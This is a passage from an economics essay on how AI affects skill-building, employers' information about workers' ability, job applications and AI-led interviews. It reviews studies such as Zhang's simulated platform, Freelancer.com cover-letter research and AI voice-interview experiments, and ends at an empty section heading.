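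Effort alone can't explain how well people work once the AI is taken away. In an experiment by Lira (2025), people who practised writing cover letters with AI put in less effort than people who practised alone, yet wrote better letters without it a day later. In a second experiment, people who practised with AI did no better than people who had only looked at an AI-written letter, so seeing a good example was apparently enough. Learning from examples may work well for cover letters or polite replies to customers, because much of what makes them good is visible on the page. It may work less well for patent claims, because a reader can't see which alternatives the lawyer rejected, or why.

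A learner also has to know whether the example is a good one. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise students need to judge AI output before learning from it. The burden is heaviest for weaker students, who know least about the subject. At a British university, a teaching assistant took over this burden for one half of a first-year economics course by checking AI-generated podcasts, quizzes and answers to common questions before students received them. Dang and Nguyen then compared marks in the two halves of the exam with those from the previous year, when neither half had such material.

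The checked material was associated with an average gain of 2.34 marks out of 50. About three-quarters of this came from the bottom fifth of marks, which works out at almost nine marks each for those students and less than one for everybody else. Nine marks is a suspiciously large effect for optional podcasts and quizzes, and the average gain weakens when the researchers leave out the lowest marks from the previous year. The fall of 24.7 percentage points in the share of marks below 60 per cent is more robust. But students may have taken revision time from the other half of the course. Nobody got unchecked AI material for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the checking.

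The judgement burden would explain why senior patent lawyers might learn more from AI than juniors. A senior can reject a bad suggestion and learn from a good one, while a junior may not be able to tell them apart. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of difference among 20 professionals. Experts more often broke the work into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied text and delegated. But inexperienced people can still learn while using AI. In *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, a podcast episode, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes a randomised trial in which law students who used AI early in their work did better on later work without it.

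Ma and colleagues also found that people who worked in ways that preserved their understanding tended to complete less of the task. A worker with a deadline therefore has a reason to learn less. Better AI won't necessarily remove this problem. *The Capability Transfer* argues that when AI is usually right, accepting its advice is sensible in each case, but accepting it every time removes the practice that builds expertise.

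### Who pays for the training?

Even a junior who wants to learn needs an employer willing to provide the training. The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo argue that juniors in professions such as law have traditionally spent long hours on research and first drafts, for less pay than the work is worth, in exchange for training from senior colleagues. If AI does this routine work, juniors have much less to offer in return.

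In a made-up example, a trainee does routine work worth $90,000 a year to a law firm, and the time senior lawyers spend teaching the trainee costs the firm $30,000. The firm can pay the trainee $60,000 and break even. If AI can then do the same work for $35,000, the trainee's work is worth no more than that to the firm, which now breaks even only if it pays the trainee $5,000.

Working for almost nothing for a couple of years is still a good investment if the training raises the trainee's later earnings by $50,000 a year. But few people can afford to live on $5,000, and banks seldom lend against future earnings. The firm is also reluctant to advance the money, because a rival that paid nothing for the training can hire the trainee once they are a good lawyer. The firm may then stop taking trainees, even though the training would be worth more than it costs. Or it may take only those whose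 families can support them, which would make access to skilled work depend more on family wealth than it does now.

AI could also make apprenticeships easier to pay for. It can do some of the teaching, and it can make juniors' work more valuable, as it seems to have done for the patent lawyers' drafts within ten days. When trainees become useful sooner, their work can cover more of the cost of their training. Whether a firm still takes them on depends on whether AI raises the value of their work by more than it lowers it by doing the routine parts without them.

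Employers who expect to need senior staff later also have a reason to keep hiring juniors, though they may change the work juniors do. *The Capability Transfer* mentions IBM's announcement that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026 and move these jobs away from coding and towards work with customers. IBM said it wanted to secure a supply of future senior staff. This makes most sense for a company that expects to keep many of the people it trains. A small firm that regularly loses its juniors to larger ones has less reason to do the same. Falling employment among young workers in some occupations would be consistent with Garicano and Rayo's argument, although it has other possible causes.

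## When AI tells employers who is skilled

Workers who become good at a job get better pay only if an employer notices. A rival company might pay more for a support agent who works well without AI, but employers often can't tell which agents do. If AI helps them judge skill, it can change pay even when nobody works any differently.

Suppose several publishers hire freelance translators by the hour. One translator's work is worth $10 an hour to them, another's $20 and a third's $30. The publishers can't tell which is which, so they offer everyone the average, $20. The best translator can earn $25 from private clients and turns the offer down. The other two are worth an average of $15, so the offer falls to that. The second translator can earn $17 privately and leaves too. Only the weakest translator remains, and the publishers pay them $10 an hour.

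This is adverse selection, the loss that arises when employers can't tell skilled from unskilled workers before hiring. Together, the three translators now produce work worth $52 an hour (25 + 17 + 10), although they could have produced $60 for the publishers. The idea comes from a 1970 article by the economist George Akerlof, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) described as probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

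Moral hazard arises after hiring, when the employer can't observe how much effort a worker puts in. A translator who gets the same hourly pay either way may skip the final check of a manuscript, and the publisher may not find out until readers complain. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* uses insurance as an example. People with full cover may become careless, and an insurer can't refuse to pay for carelessness it can't observe.

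Now suppose only one publisher needs a translator, for a 100-page manual. A fast translator would accept as little as $100 for the job, but a slow one would want at least $160. If the publisher can't tell them apart and wants to be sure someone accepts, it has to offer $160. If the fast translator takes the job, $60 of the pay is an information rent, which is extra pay a worker gets because the employer doesn't know the worker's skill or effort. The slow translator would get no rent, because $160 only just covers the effort.

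A reliable AI assessment of each translator would help the best ones where publishers compete and hurt them where there is only one publisher. Competing publishers would win back the two translators who had left, at $30 and $20 an hour, and the weakest would still earn $10. The lone publisher would offer the fast translator $100 and keep the other $60 for itself.

### How information sets pay

In practice, employers usually know something about a worker's skill. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, analysed how pay depends on the quality of that information. In their model, employers see a score that equals the worker's true productivity plus a random error. The score's reliability, *r*, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in productivity:

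*r* = variance of productivity / (variance of productivity + variance of the error).

A very high score probably includes some good luck, so a sensible employer treats it as evidence of a somewhat less exceptional worker. The less reliable the score, the closer the employer's estimate stays to the average for the group. If employers compete, they have to pay what they expect the worker to produce. Good and bad luck cancel out across many workers with the same productivity, so on average

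expected wage = (1 − *r*) × average productivity + *r* × own productivity.

With a reliability of 0, everyone earns the average, and with a reliability of 1, everyone earns what they produce. The table applies the formula to the three translators, now assuming that none of them has private clients.

| Productivity per hour | Expected wage, *r* = 0.3 | Expected wage, *r* = 0.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
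| $10 | $17 | $12 | −$5 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 | 0 |
| $30 | $23 | $28 | +$5 |

The hourly pay gap between the best and the weakest translator grows from $6 to $16, and the ratio of their pay rises from about 1.35 to 2.33. The three translators together still produce and earn $60 an hour, and the best translator's extra $5 comes entirely from the weakest translator's pay.

This requires a large improvement in information. For these three workers, a reliability of 0.3 corresponds to a typical error of about $12.50 an hour in the employer's measure of productivity, and 0.8 to about $4. Some labour markets start with even less information. On the freelance market in *Making Talk Cheap*, workers' visible characteristics explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in their ability. If employers had no other information, *r* would be 0.03, and the best and weakest translators would earn $20.30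 and $19.70.

The middle worker's pay stays the same here only because this worker is exactly average. When most workers are low-skilled, the average is lower, so a medium-skilled worker is above it and gains a little from better information.

The formula also assumes that every employer has the same information. Fang and Moro (2010) state this condition explicitly in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, but it could easily fail when employers use AI. A company that uses AI to monitor its staff may discover that one worker produces $30 an hour, while its rivals still see an average applicant and offer $20. It can then keep the worker for slightly more than $20. A rating that every employer on a platform can see would push the wage towards $30. So whether better information raises skilled workers' pay depends partly on who owns it. A worker who could take the company's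 assessment to a rival would be in a much stronger bargaining position.

Reliability can also differ between groups of workers. Suppose native and non-native speakers are equally productive on average, but AI judges native speakers' work with a reliability of 0.8 and non-native speakers' work with a reliability of 0.3. A translator who produces $30 an hour would earn $28 as a native speaker and $23 as a non-native speaker. Weak translators would earn less as native speakers than as non-native speakers, so the two groups would earn the same on average. But if there were only a few good jobs, most would go to native speakers, because more of them would have a high expected productivity. Fang and Moro describe a model by Cornell and Welch in which the share of jobs going to the group that is judged more reliably approaches 100 per cent as the number of candidates per job rises.

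### Where extra output could come from

Better information increases total output only if someone acts differently because of it. Employers might, for example, match people to jobs better. Suppose one of the three translators must take on a difficult legal contract while the other two carry on with ordinary work. The best translator would produce $45 an hour on the contract, the second $20 and the weakest nothing. Together, the three would produce an average of about $61.70 an hour if publishers chose at random, and $75 if they knew whom to choose.

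The weakest translator is still worse off. When nobody can tell the three translators apart, each earns about $20.60, and when everybody can, they earn $45, $20 and $10. The extra output is enough to compensate the weakest translator, but in a competitive market nobody has a reason to do so.

People may also invest more in their skills if employers can measure them more reliably. In a model by Lundberg and Startz that Fang and Moro review, workers decide how much training to pay for before they look for a job. If reliability is 0.3, a worker whose productivity rises by $1 gets only 30 cents more in pay, so training often isn't worthwhile for the worker even when it is for society. The net benefit of training in the model is proportional to *r*(1 − *r*/2), where *r* is reliability, so it reaches 51 per cent of its maximum when reliability is 0.3 and 96 per cent when it is 0.8. This could help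 low-skilled workers in the long run if they can afford the training, but it doesn't help those who are assessed before they have trained.

Workers may also benefit if employers become less cautious. Employers who dislike risk pay less for workers they are unsure about, and the uncertainty that remains after seeing a score is proportional to 1 − *r*. If this uncertainty lowers every worker's pay by $3.50 an hour at a reliability of 0.3, it would lower it by only $1 at 0.8. Everyone's pay would rise by $2.50, halving the weakest translator's $5 loss.

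Better information about effort works differently. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, a Nobel lecture, explains it with a worker who gets a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured performance. Measured performance is effort plus luck. A larger bonus makes the worker try harder, but it also makes pay depend more on luck, and the employer has to compensate a worker who dislikes risk. The best bonus rate is

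*α* = 1 / (1 + *kσ*²*c*″),

where *k* is the worker's dislike of risk, *σ*² is the variance of the luck in the measure, and *c*″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. If *k* and *c*″ are both 1 and AI reduces *σ*² from 1 to 0.25, the best bonus rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8. When the cost of effort is *e*²/2, effort rises by the same 60 per cent, and the value of the work minus the costs of effort and risk rises from 0.25 to 0.40. Under competition the worker gets this gain, so even a low-skilled worker could benefit from better monitoring.

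For a worker who doesn't mind risk, *k* is zero and the best bonus rate is 1 however noisy the measure is, because good and bad luck average out. Better measurement then has no effect on effort, provided the employer already had an unbiased measure of performance.

### A simulated labour platform

In a simulation published in February 2025, Zhang modelled a labour platform where employers hire workers of high, medium and low ability, who make up about 30, 20 and 50 per cent of the workforce. Generative AI gives employers one signal about each worker's ability and another about their effort, and employers can use both in their contracts. Zhang ran the simulation for five to ten cycles under competition, oligopoly (a few employers) and monopoly (a single employer).

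The table shows how workers' welfare, meaning pay minus the cost of effort, changes when employers have the AI signals. The last column weights the three changes by each group's share of the workforce, assuming they are changes per worker.

| Market | High ability | Medium ability | Low ability | Change in gap between high and low | Average change per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | +1.86 | +0.66 | +0.22 | +1.64 | +0.80 |
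| Oligopoly | +0.52 | +0.23 | +0.13 | +0.39 | +0.27 |
| Monopoly | −0.55 | +0.09 | +0.02 | −0.57 | −0.14 |

High-ability workers are 30 per cent of the workforce, but under competition they get about 70 per cent of workers' total gain. Medium-ability workers get about 17 per cent, and low-ability workers, who are half the workforce, get about 14 per cent. Under oligopoly, high-ability workers' share of the gain falls to about 58 per cent.

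If the figures are instead totals for each group, the gains are even more unequal. The low-ability group's 0.22 would be spread over more people than the high-ability group's 1.86, so a high-ability worker would gain about 14 times as much as a low-ability one, rather than eight times.

Zhang emphasises the danger that workers will become stratified under oligopoly, but the absolute gap grows about four times as much under competition. It shrinks only under monopoly, because high-ability workers lose while the other two groups gain almost nothing. All three groups do best out of AI under competition and worst under monopoly, so judging the markets only by the gap would favour the one that is worst for everybody.

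The paper doesn't give workers' welfare before AI, so we can't tell whether the ratio gap widened or narrowed. If a low-ability worker's welfare starts at 1 in the competitive market and a high-ability worker's at 3, they end up at 1.22 and 4.86, and the ratio rises from 3 to almost 4. If the high-ability worker's welfare starts at 10 instead, it rises to 11.86, and the ratio falls from 10 to about 9.7, because the low-ability worker gains 22 per cent and the high-ability worker less than 19 per cent. The ratio gap widens only if high-ability workers start with less than about 8.5 times the welfare of low-ability ones. It seems likely that they do, but this is a guess.

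Medium-ability workers raised their effort most under competition but gained only about a third as much welfare as high-ability workers. This can happen because people who choose their effort sensibly stop when the burden of working a little harder roughly equals the extra pay, so a slight increase in effort does little for their welfare. Better pay for the work they were already doing helps them more, and high-ability workers seem to have received most of that.

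### Do the results fit the theory?

The pure wage formula predicts gains in the same order as the simulated competitive market, but it predicts that low-ability workers lose, whereas in the simulation they gain 0.22. If high-, medium- and low-ability workers produce $30, $20 and $10 an hour and are in the same proportions as on Zhang's platform, average productivity is $18. Raising reliability from 0.3 to 0.8 then increases the high-ability wage by $6 and the medium-ability wage by $1, and reduces the low-ability wage by $4.

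Something other than redistribution must therefore have helped them. The end of adverse selection could explain it, if the better workers had already left and the weakest had nothing more to lose. But in the example of the three translators, ending adverse selection leaves the weakest no better off. The other obvious explanation is effort, which rose by 7.7 per cent among low-ability workers.

But it's hard to see why better signals should have raised effort in this model. Zhang's workers care only about pay minus the cost of effort and don't mind risk, so Holmström's result for such workers should apply. The condition that determines effort in Zhang's theory doesn't include the noise in the AI's signal, so a more accurate signal can't change effort through that condition. Effort could still rise if employers had no measure of it before AI and started paying bonuses once they had one. That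 would be a reasonable assumption for some jobs, but the effect would come from introducing bonuses, not from the AI's accuracy. The paper leaves out key parameters, so readers can't rerun the simulation to see what drove the increase.

The claim that low-skilled workers also gain is the most surprising result for the competitive market, and the basic theory supports it least. The gain for high-ability workers is better supported, because the wage formula gives them higher pay as soon as employers can identify them, whether or not anybody works harder.

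Zhang writes that under monopoly, medium-ability workers' welfare falls, but the paper's table shows it rising by 0.09. Here the text is closer to the standard theory. *Microeconomics 2*, a set of lecture notes by Ray (2012), explains how a single buyer or seller deals with people whose type it can't observe. The most able earn the largest information rent, those in the middle earn a smaller one, and the least able earn none. A buyer or seller that could identify everyone perfectly would take all of these rents. So AI should reduce medium-ability workers' welfare, while low-ability workers have no rent to lose. The loss of 0.55 for high-ability workers and the near-zero change for low-ability ones fit this well, so the figure for the medium group may be an error. With imperfect signals, though, the theory doesn't rule out a small gain.

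Ray's notes also explain why a monopolist might give less-skilled workers more work once it can identify them, without making them better off. If it can't tell who is slow, the lone publisher could cut the fast translator's rent by offering two jobs. Anyone who claims to be slow gets a 60-page job for $96, which just covers a slow translator's effort. A fast translator could do those 60 pages at a cost of $60 and keep $36, so the publisher must offer at least $136 for the full 100 pages. This cuts the rent from $60 to $36, but the slow translator loses 40 pages of work that may have been worth doing. With a reliable AI assessment, the publisher can instead offer the slow translator all 100 pages for $160. More work gets done, but the slow translator is no better off, because the pay still only covers the effort.

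One of Zhang's theoretical results concerns the information rents of "low-quality agents", but in the standard model the least able workers have no such rents to lose. Workers earn these rents because they could profit by passing for someone less able, and the least able have nobody to imitate. If AI takes rents from workers, it takes them mainly from the high-skilled, as the simulated monopoly shows.

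Zhang's account of employers' profits doesn't match the results either. Zhang describes profits as improving, but the paper's figures show employers earning less on high- and medium-ability workers. For high-ability workers, the wage formula predicts this. At a reliability of 0.3, publishers pay the best translator $23 an hour for work worth $30 and the weakest $17 for work worth $10, so they make $7 on the best and lose $7 on the weakest. At 0.8, the profit and the loss both shrink to $2. A fall in profit on skilled workers is therefore a sign that competition is working, and the figures are more believable here than Zhang's description.

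Despite these faults, the simulation usefully illustrates how market structure can reverse the effect of the same technology, as the theory also implies. But its numbers have no natural unit, and there is no way to tell how much they would change with different assumptions. A figure such as "eight times" describes the simulated platform and shouldn't be used as an estimate for a real one. The results would be more informative if they included welfare before AI and the missing parameters, and if the accuracy of each signal were varied separately. If low-ability workers still gained when only the signal of ability improved, their gain wouldn't depend on the unexplained rise in effort.

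### When the signal is wrong or incomplete

The simulation can't show whether real AI systems give employers better information, because it assumes that they do. An experiment in Chinese insurance suggests that AI can help a business while making its information about people worse. Liu's *AI & Insurance* describes a trial with 11,125 independent agents from August to November 2021. Half received AI predictions of how likely each consumer was to buy, based on the consumer's responses to online advertisements.

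According to Liu (2024), the predictions raised the agents' sales by 14 per cent. But agents who had them collected less information of their own and brought in riskier customers without steering them towards more expensive policies, so adverse selection got worse. The AI predicted only who would buy, and it drew the agents' attention away from who was a good risk. The agents were selling insurance rather than hiring, and the AI wasn't generative, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a labour market. Still, a recruiter with a tool that predicts which applicants will accept an offer or do well in an interview could similarly pay less attention to which of them are skilled.

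AI signals of effort carry a similar risk, since they are likely to cover the parts of a job that leave a digital trace. Holmström considers a worker with one task that the employer can measure perfectly, such as the quantity sold, and another that it can hardly measure, such as maintaining the firm's reputation. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a strong bonus for the first takes effort away from the second. The employer may do better with a weak bonus for both, or no bonus. In that case, counting a translator's pages per hour more accurately does not justify paying more for each page.

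Holmström's example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which gave its branch managers strong incentives to sell more products to existing customers and measured their results every day. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The fake accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and lost far more from the damage to its reputation.

Such a measure can also rate skilled workers below less skilled ones. A very good translator may spend an hour on a sentence that a weaker translator wouldn't recognise as difficult. If AI counts pages and misses the difference in quality, the better translator gets the lower score, and giving the score more weight shifts pay towards the weaker one. The wage formula doesn't allow for this, because it treats errors as random and unrelated to skill. The risk is probably greatest in work where much of the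 skill is noticing problems that others overlook.

An accurate signal of skill may become less accurate once workers know how employers use it. Ray points out that people won't reveal their type if they expect the other side to use it against them later. On a platform with a single dominant employer, a translator who finishes early may earn less per page on the next job. The safest response is to work more slowly while the AI measures their speed, which would make skilled workers look average and waste some of their ability. Competition among employers would weaken this motive, because a record of fast work would then attract better offers.

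Workers can also use AI to change what employers see. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) finds that before an AI writing tool arrived on one freelance platform, how well a cover letter fitted the job strongly predicted whom employers chose. But employers can learn much less about an applicant from a letter that AI could tailor for anyone.

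## When AI changes job applications and interviews

Before chatbots, a tailored cover letter was useful to employers mainly because it took effort to write. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how people can reveal their skill by doing something that takes effort or money, which economists call costly signalling. This works only if skilled workers need less effort or money to send the signal than others do, and if the reward makes sending it worthwhile only for skilled workers.

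Suppose a publisher advertises for someone to translate a contract. A translator who knows the subject can write a specific reply in ten minutes, while a weaker one needs forty. If both value their time at $30 an hour, the reply costs the first translator $5 and the second $20. If a specific reply raises expected earnings by $12, only the first translator will write one, so the publisher can treat it as a sign of skill. Once a chatbot can write the reply for a few cents, both translators send one, and the publisher can't tell them apart. Specific replies then stop raising expected earnings, so the skilled translator saves $5 worth of time but loses an advantage worth $12.

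### What employers learned from a proposal

Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert tested this idea in *Making Talk Cheap* with data from Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024.

The researchers measured tailoring by having an AI model compare each proposal with the job post it answered. The model gave the proposal 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine questions. Five questions, which counted double, were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, English and tone. The total was rescaled to run from 0 to 18. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring.

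Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (about three points) improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Employers seemed to care about the tailoring, since the four general criteria had no detectable value to them. Workers spent an average of only a minute and a half on each application, but those who took longer wrote more tailored proposals. Among hired workers, those whose proposals scored three points higher were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

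By the spring of 2024, the value of a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher had fallen to about $15. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and the AI-written proposals that took longer scored lower. The score no longer predicted a five-star rating, so employers who still paid extra for a tailored proposal may have been getting nothing for it. Scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn much about the workers from the differences.

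### A market without written signals

These comparisons don't show which workers lost jobs as a result, and AI may have changed the market in other ways at the same time. Galdin and Silbert therefore used data from before ChatGPT to build a model of the market. In the model, putting effort *e* into an application costs a worker *e*² / (2 × exp(*a*)), where *a* is ability, so the same effort costs a more able worker less. They infer each worker's ability from the effort and price the worker chose. They estimate that employers would pay about $52 more for a worker whose ability is one standard deviation higher.

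They then simulated the same market with free AI writing. In this simulation, employers learn nothing from proposals and have to choose by price and by visible characteristics such as reputation and country, which reveal little about ability. In the table, "surplus" means welfare.

| Outcome | Change when written signals disappear |
|---|---|
| Hiring of workers in the top fifth for ability | −19% |
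| Hiring of workers in the bottom fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' surplus | −4% |
| Employers' surplus | Up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

Hiring shifts from the top half of the ability range to the bottom half, so workers near the middle are probably affected least. Most of the effect is on which workers get the jobs. The total loss is small because employers hire less able workers but also pay less, and workers no longer spend time on proposals.

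The result also depends on what it costs skilled workers to do the job. Someone with better offers elsewhere needs higher pay to take it. On Freelancer.com, more able workers tend to have slightly higher costs (the correlation is 0.19), so employers who choose by price more often hire less able workers. If the most able workers had the lowest costs, they would win jobs on price, and the loss of written signals would do much less harm. The next table shows how hiring changes for workers at the extremes of both ability and cost.

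| Ability | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Bottom fifth | +13.8% | +38.6% |

Able workers with high costs lose the most, because their proposals used to make up for their high prices. But able workers with low costs also lose almost 15 per cent, so much of the damage comes from employers failing to recognise ability. The workers who gain 38.6 per cent were seldom hired before and still aren't hired often.

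The simulation probably overstates what has happened so far, because it removes written signals entirely, while real employers still gave them some weight. It also doesn't let employers respond with tests or longer conversations. "Ability" here means the kind that people reveal by putting effort into an application. An excellent programmer who hates writing proposals would count as low-ability, but AI might help them get the work they deserve.

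### When the writing tool arrived

Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye studied the arrival of the platform's AI tool more directly in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. Freelancer.com launched the tool in April 2023 for workers on its more expensive membership plans, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The researchers compared workers with and without access, using 5.8 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs. They measured how well each letter was tailored by how closely its important words matched those in the job post.

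Using the tool made letters 1.31 standard deviations more tailored. The effect of having access was less than half as large for workers whose earlier letters were one standard deviation better than average, so weaker writers gained most, as they did in the experiments on writing tasks. Narrowing the gap between writers is a benefit in ordinary writing tasks, but in job applications it removes the differences that employers were looking for.

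After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from an employer to an applicant) weakened by 52 per cent. It weakened by 36 per cent even for letters written without the tool, so workers who still wrote their own letters benefited less from tailoring them. Employers who had recently hired on the platform discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't. They also relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose link with callbacks became 22 per cent stronger, but the link between reputation and job offers didn't change significantly.

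Cui, Dias and Ye found no change in wages or in the share of jobs filled or completed over the following five months, whereas wages fell by 5 per cent in the simulated market. The two results are compatible if employers lost only part of the information in letters and replaced some of it by looking at past reviews. But who gets hired can change even when the totals are stable, and this study has no measure of ability that would reveal such a change.

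AI-written letters may still contain some information about the applicant. Workers submitted more than three-quarters of them within a minute of using the tool, but those who had written better letters before it arrived spent longer editing. A given worker was also more likely to win a job when they edited the letter more. This may be because people edit more when a job suits them, or because employers notice improvements that a measure of tailoring misses. The second explanation would show how more work could help AI-assisted proposals succeed, even though Galdin and Silbert found that those that took longer scored lower on tailoring.

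### When AI could make skill easier to see

AI doesn't have to hide skill. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show that its effect depends on whether it improves experts' applications more than other people's. In their model, the quality of an application is the sum of the applicant's effort, expertise, boost from AI and luck. Let *V* be the variance of expertise, *B* the variance of the boost, *N* the variance of luck, and *c* the covariance between expertise and the boost, which is positive if AI helps experts more. The share of the variation in expertise that an employer can infer from applications is then

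(*V* + *c*)² / [*V*(*V* + *B* + 2*c* + *N*)].

Without AI, this share is *V* / (*V* + *N*), the reliability in the wage formula. If *V* and *N* are both 1, employers can infer 50 per cent of the variation. Suppose AI arrives and *B* is 0.25. The share falls to 32 per cent if AI helps non-experts more (*c* = −0.25) and rises to 57 per cent if it helps experts more (*c* = 0.25). If *c* is zero, the share still falls, to 44 per cent, because some applicants get more out of AI than others for reasons unrelated to their expertise. AI therefore has to help experts clearly more than non-experts to make hiring more accurate, unless it helps non-experts so much that they overtake the experts, which seems unlikely.

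In 2023, Cowgill and colleagues asked 343 people to write job applications or business pitches, both in a field they knew and in one they didn't. Everyone wrote without ChatGPT first and could then use it to revise. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing judged whether each writer was an expert, knowing which texts ChatGPT might have improved. They estimate that access to ChatGPT made these judgements 4 to 9 per cent less accurate. The evaluators also offered 6 to 9 per cent more for other evidence, such as a background check.

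However, the evaluators were poor at identifying experts' texts even without AI. Half of the texts were by experts, so anyone who always put the chance that a text was by an expert at 50 per cent would have had an average squared error of 0.25. The evaluators did worse, averaging about 0.3 with or without ChatGPT. The loss of accuracy appears only in how uncertain they were and in the logarithm of their errors. The study therefore suggests that AI made already weak information slightly weaker.

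Among writers from countries where English isn't the main language, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and there were signs that it made evaluators more accurate. One possible reason is that these experts already knew the English terms in their field and could use them to direct ChatGPT. If so, AI could help skilled people whose poor English had been hiding their skill. But the estimates for this group are less certain, since only one of the two accuracy measures improved significantly.

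The evidence from conventional employers is less dramatic. In *Labor market signals* (2026), accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students in the Netherlands write application letters for an entry-level job at one of four large companies. Some students could use ChatGPT, and recruiters at the companies graded the letters without knowing which students had access. Access improved letters by 0.22 standard deviations on average and by about 0.32 near the bottom of the range, but it had no clear effect on how likely recruiters were to offer an interview.

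ChatGPT mainly improved the introductions and closings of application letters, but recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's reasons for wanting the job. It removed more than a third of the language errors but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. Students asked it to help explain their motivation, but those sections didn't improve significantly. The experiment used GPT-3.5, so this may not hold for newer models, which may explain more convincingly why someone wants a job.

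In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues had 401 recruiters judge a sample of the letters. The recruiters were no better than chance at telling which writers had used ChatGPT. When told who had used it, the recruiters gave more credit to the best letters written without it. A skilled applicant who writes without ChatGPT can therefore benefit from proving it, but usually cannot. Using a model based on these results, the researchers estimate that AI-written letters could reduce the efficiency of matching workers to jobs by up to 0.8 per cent.

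### AI as the interviewer

Employers can also use AI to collect information that an application doesn't contain. Interviews take recruiters' time, so companies usually interview only a small number of applicants. AI can interview thousands of people and ask them all comparable questions.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports the largest experiment. A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants, mostly for customer-service jobs, to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. The main comparison between human and AI interviews covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment.

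Applicants interviewed by AI were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), also reports that 18 per cent more of them started work and 17 per cent more stayed for at least 30 days. Both increases are measured across all applicants. People who started work after an AI interview therefore stayed at about 99 per cent of the rate of those who started after a human one (1.17/1.18), so more people stayed because the firm hired more.

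Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in the productivity of those hired, even though more people were hired. They attribute this to the AI's consistency. Human interviewers vary in what they ask and how they ask it, so interviews differ partly because of who conducts them. The AI's interviews were more structured and seem to have collected more relevant information. This suggests that human interviews had led recruiters to reject some people who could do the job.

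When applicants had a choice, 78 per cent chose the AI interviewer, and those with lower test scores were more likely to do so. They may have expected it to treat them more fairly, or found it less intimidating or easier to schedule. Their preference doesn't show that they benefited more than high scorers. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical problems disrupted about 7 per cent of the AI interviews, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review them.

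Two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform that sells AI interviews, tested more directly whether these interviews help employers choose better candidates. In the first, reported in *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed a 30- to 40-minute AI interview. Recruiters then drew up shortlists. Some saw only the résumés and a score for how well each matched the job, while others also saw the AI's report. A hiring manager interviewed everyone shortlisted without knowing how they had been selected.

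Of the candidates chosen with the AI report, 46 per cent passed the final interview, compared with 29 per cent of those chosen without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 34 percentage points. In the second experiment, with 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job, the difference was 20 points but could have been due to chance. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, which has an obvious stake in the result, but this is less likely to have affected the outcome because the hiring managers did not know how candidates had been shortlisted.

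The interviews seem to have helped partly by checking what applicants had written. In the second experiment, about 21 per cent of those who completed an interview listed a required skill on their résumé but showed no familiarity with it. An independent expert who reviewed 60 recordings agreed with 96 per cent of the AI's judgements about whether a candidate had a skill. With the AI report, recruiters also chose people with weaker résumé scores, so the interview helped some applicants who could do more than their résumés suggested.

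Aka and colleagues didn't measure how well people later did their jobs. A hiring manager can be wrong, and an AI interview might be good at finding people who interview well. Jabarian and Henkel's result is valuable because they did measure productivity, though it shows only that performance didn't fall.

An interview also can't identify skilled people who don't take it. About three-quarters of the applicants micro1 invited to an interview didn't complete it. Those who did were more likely than the others to report a new job five months later, even if they had failed the interview, which suggests they were searching harder. Résumé quality, education, experience and gender together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in who dropped out.

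Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, studied interviews in which applicants record answers without an interviewer and AI assesses them. According to Aka and colleagues, the experiment randomly assigned about 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs to this kind of interview, a live online interview or no interview. Requiring the AI-assessed interview reduced the share who continued with their application by about 53 per cent. It was most likely to put off women and the most qualified applicants. This is another route to adverse selection, since the interview meant to identify the best candidates makes them more likely to leave. The loss may be smaller where applicants have fewer alternatives or the AI can hold a two-way conversation.

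### Why short records are harder to judge

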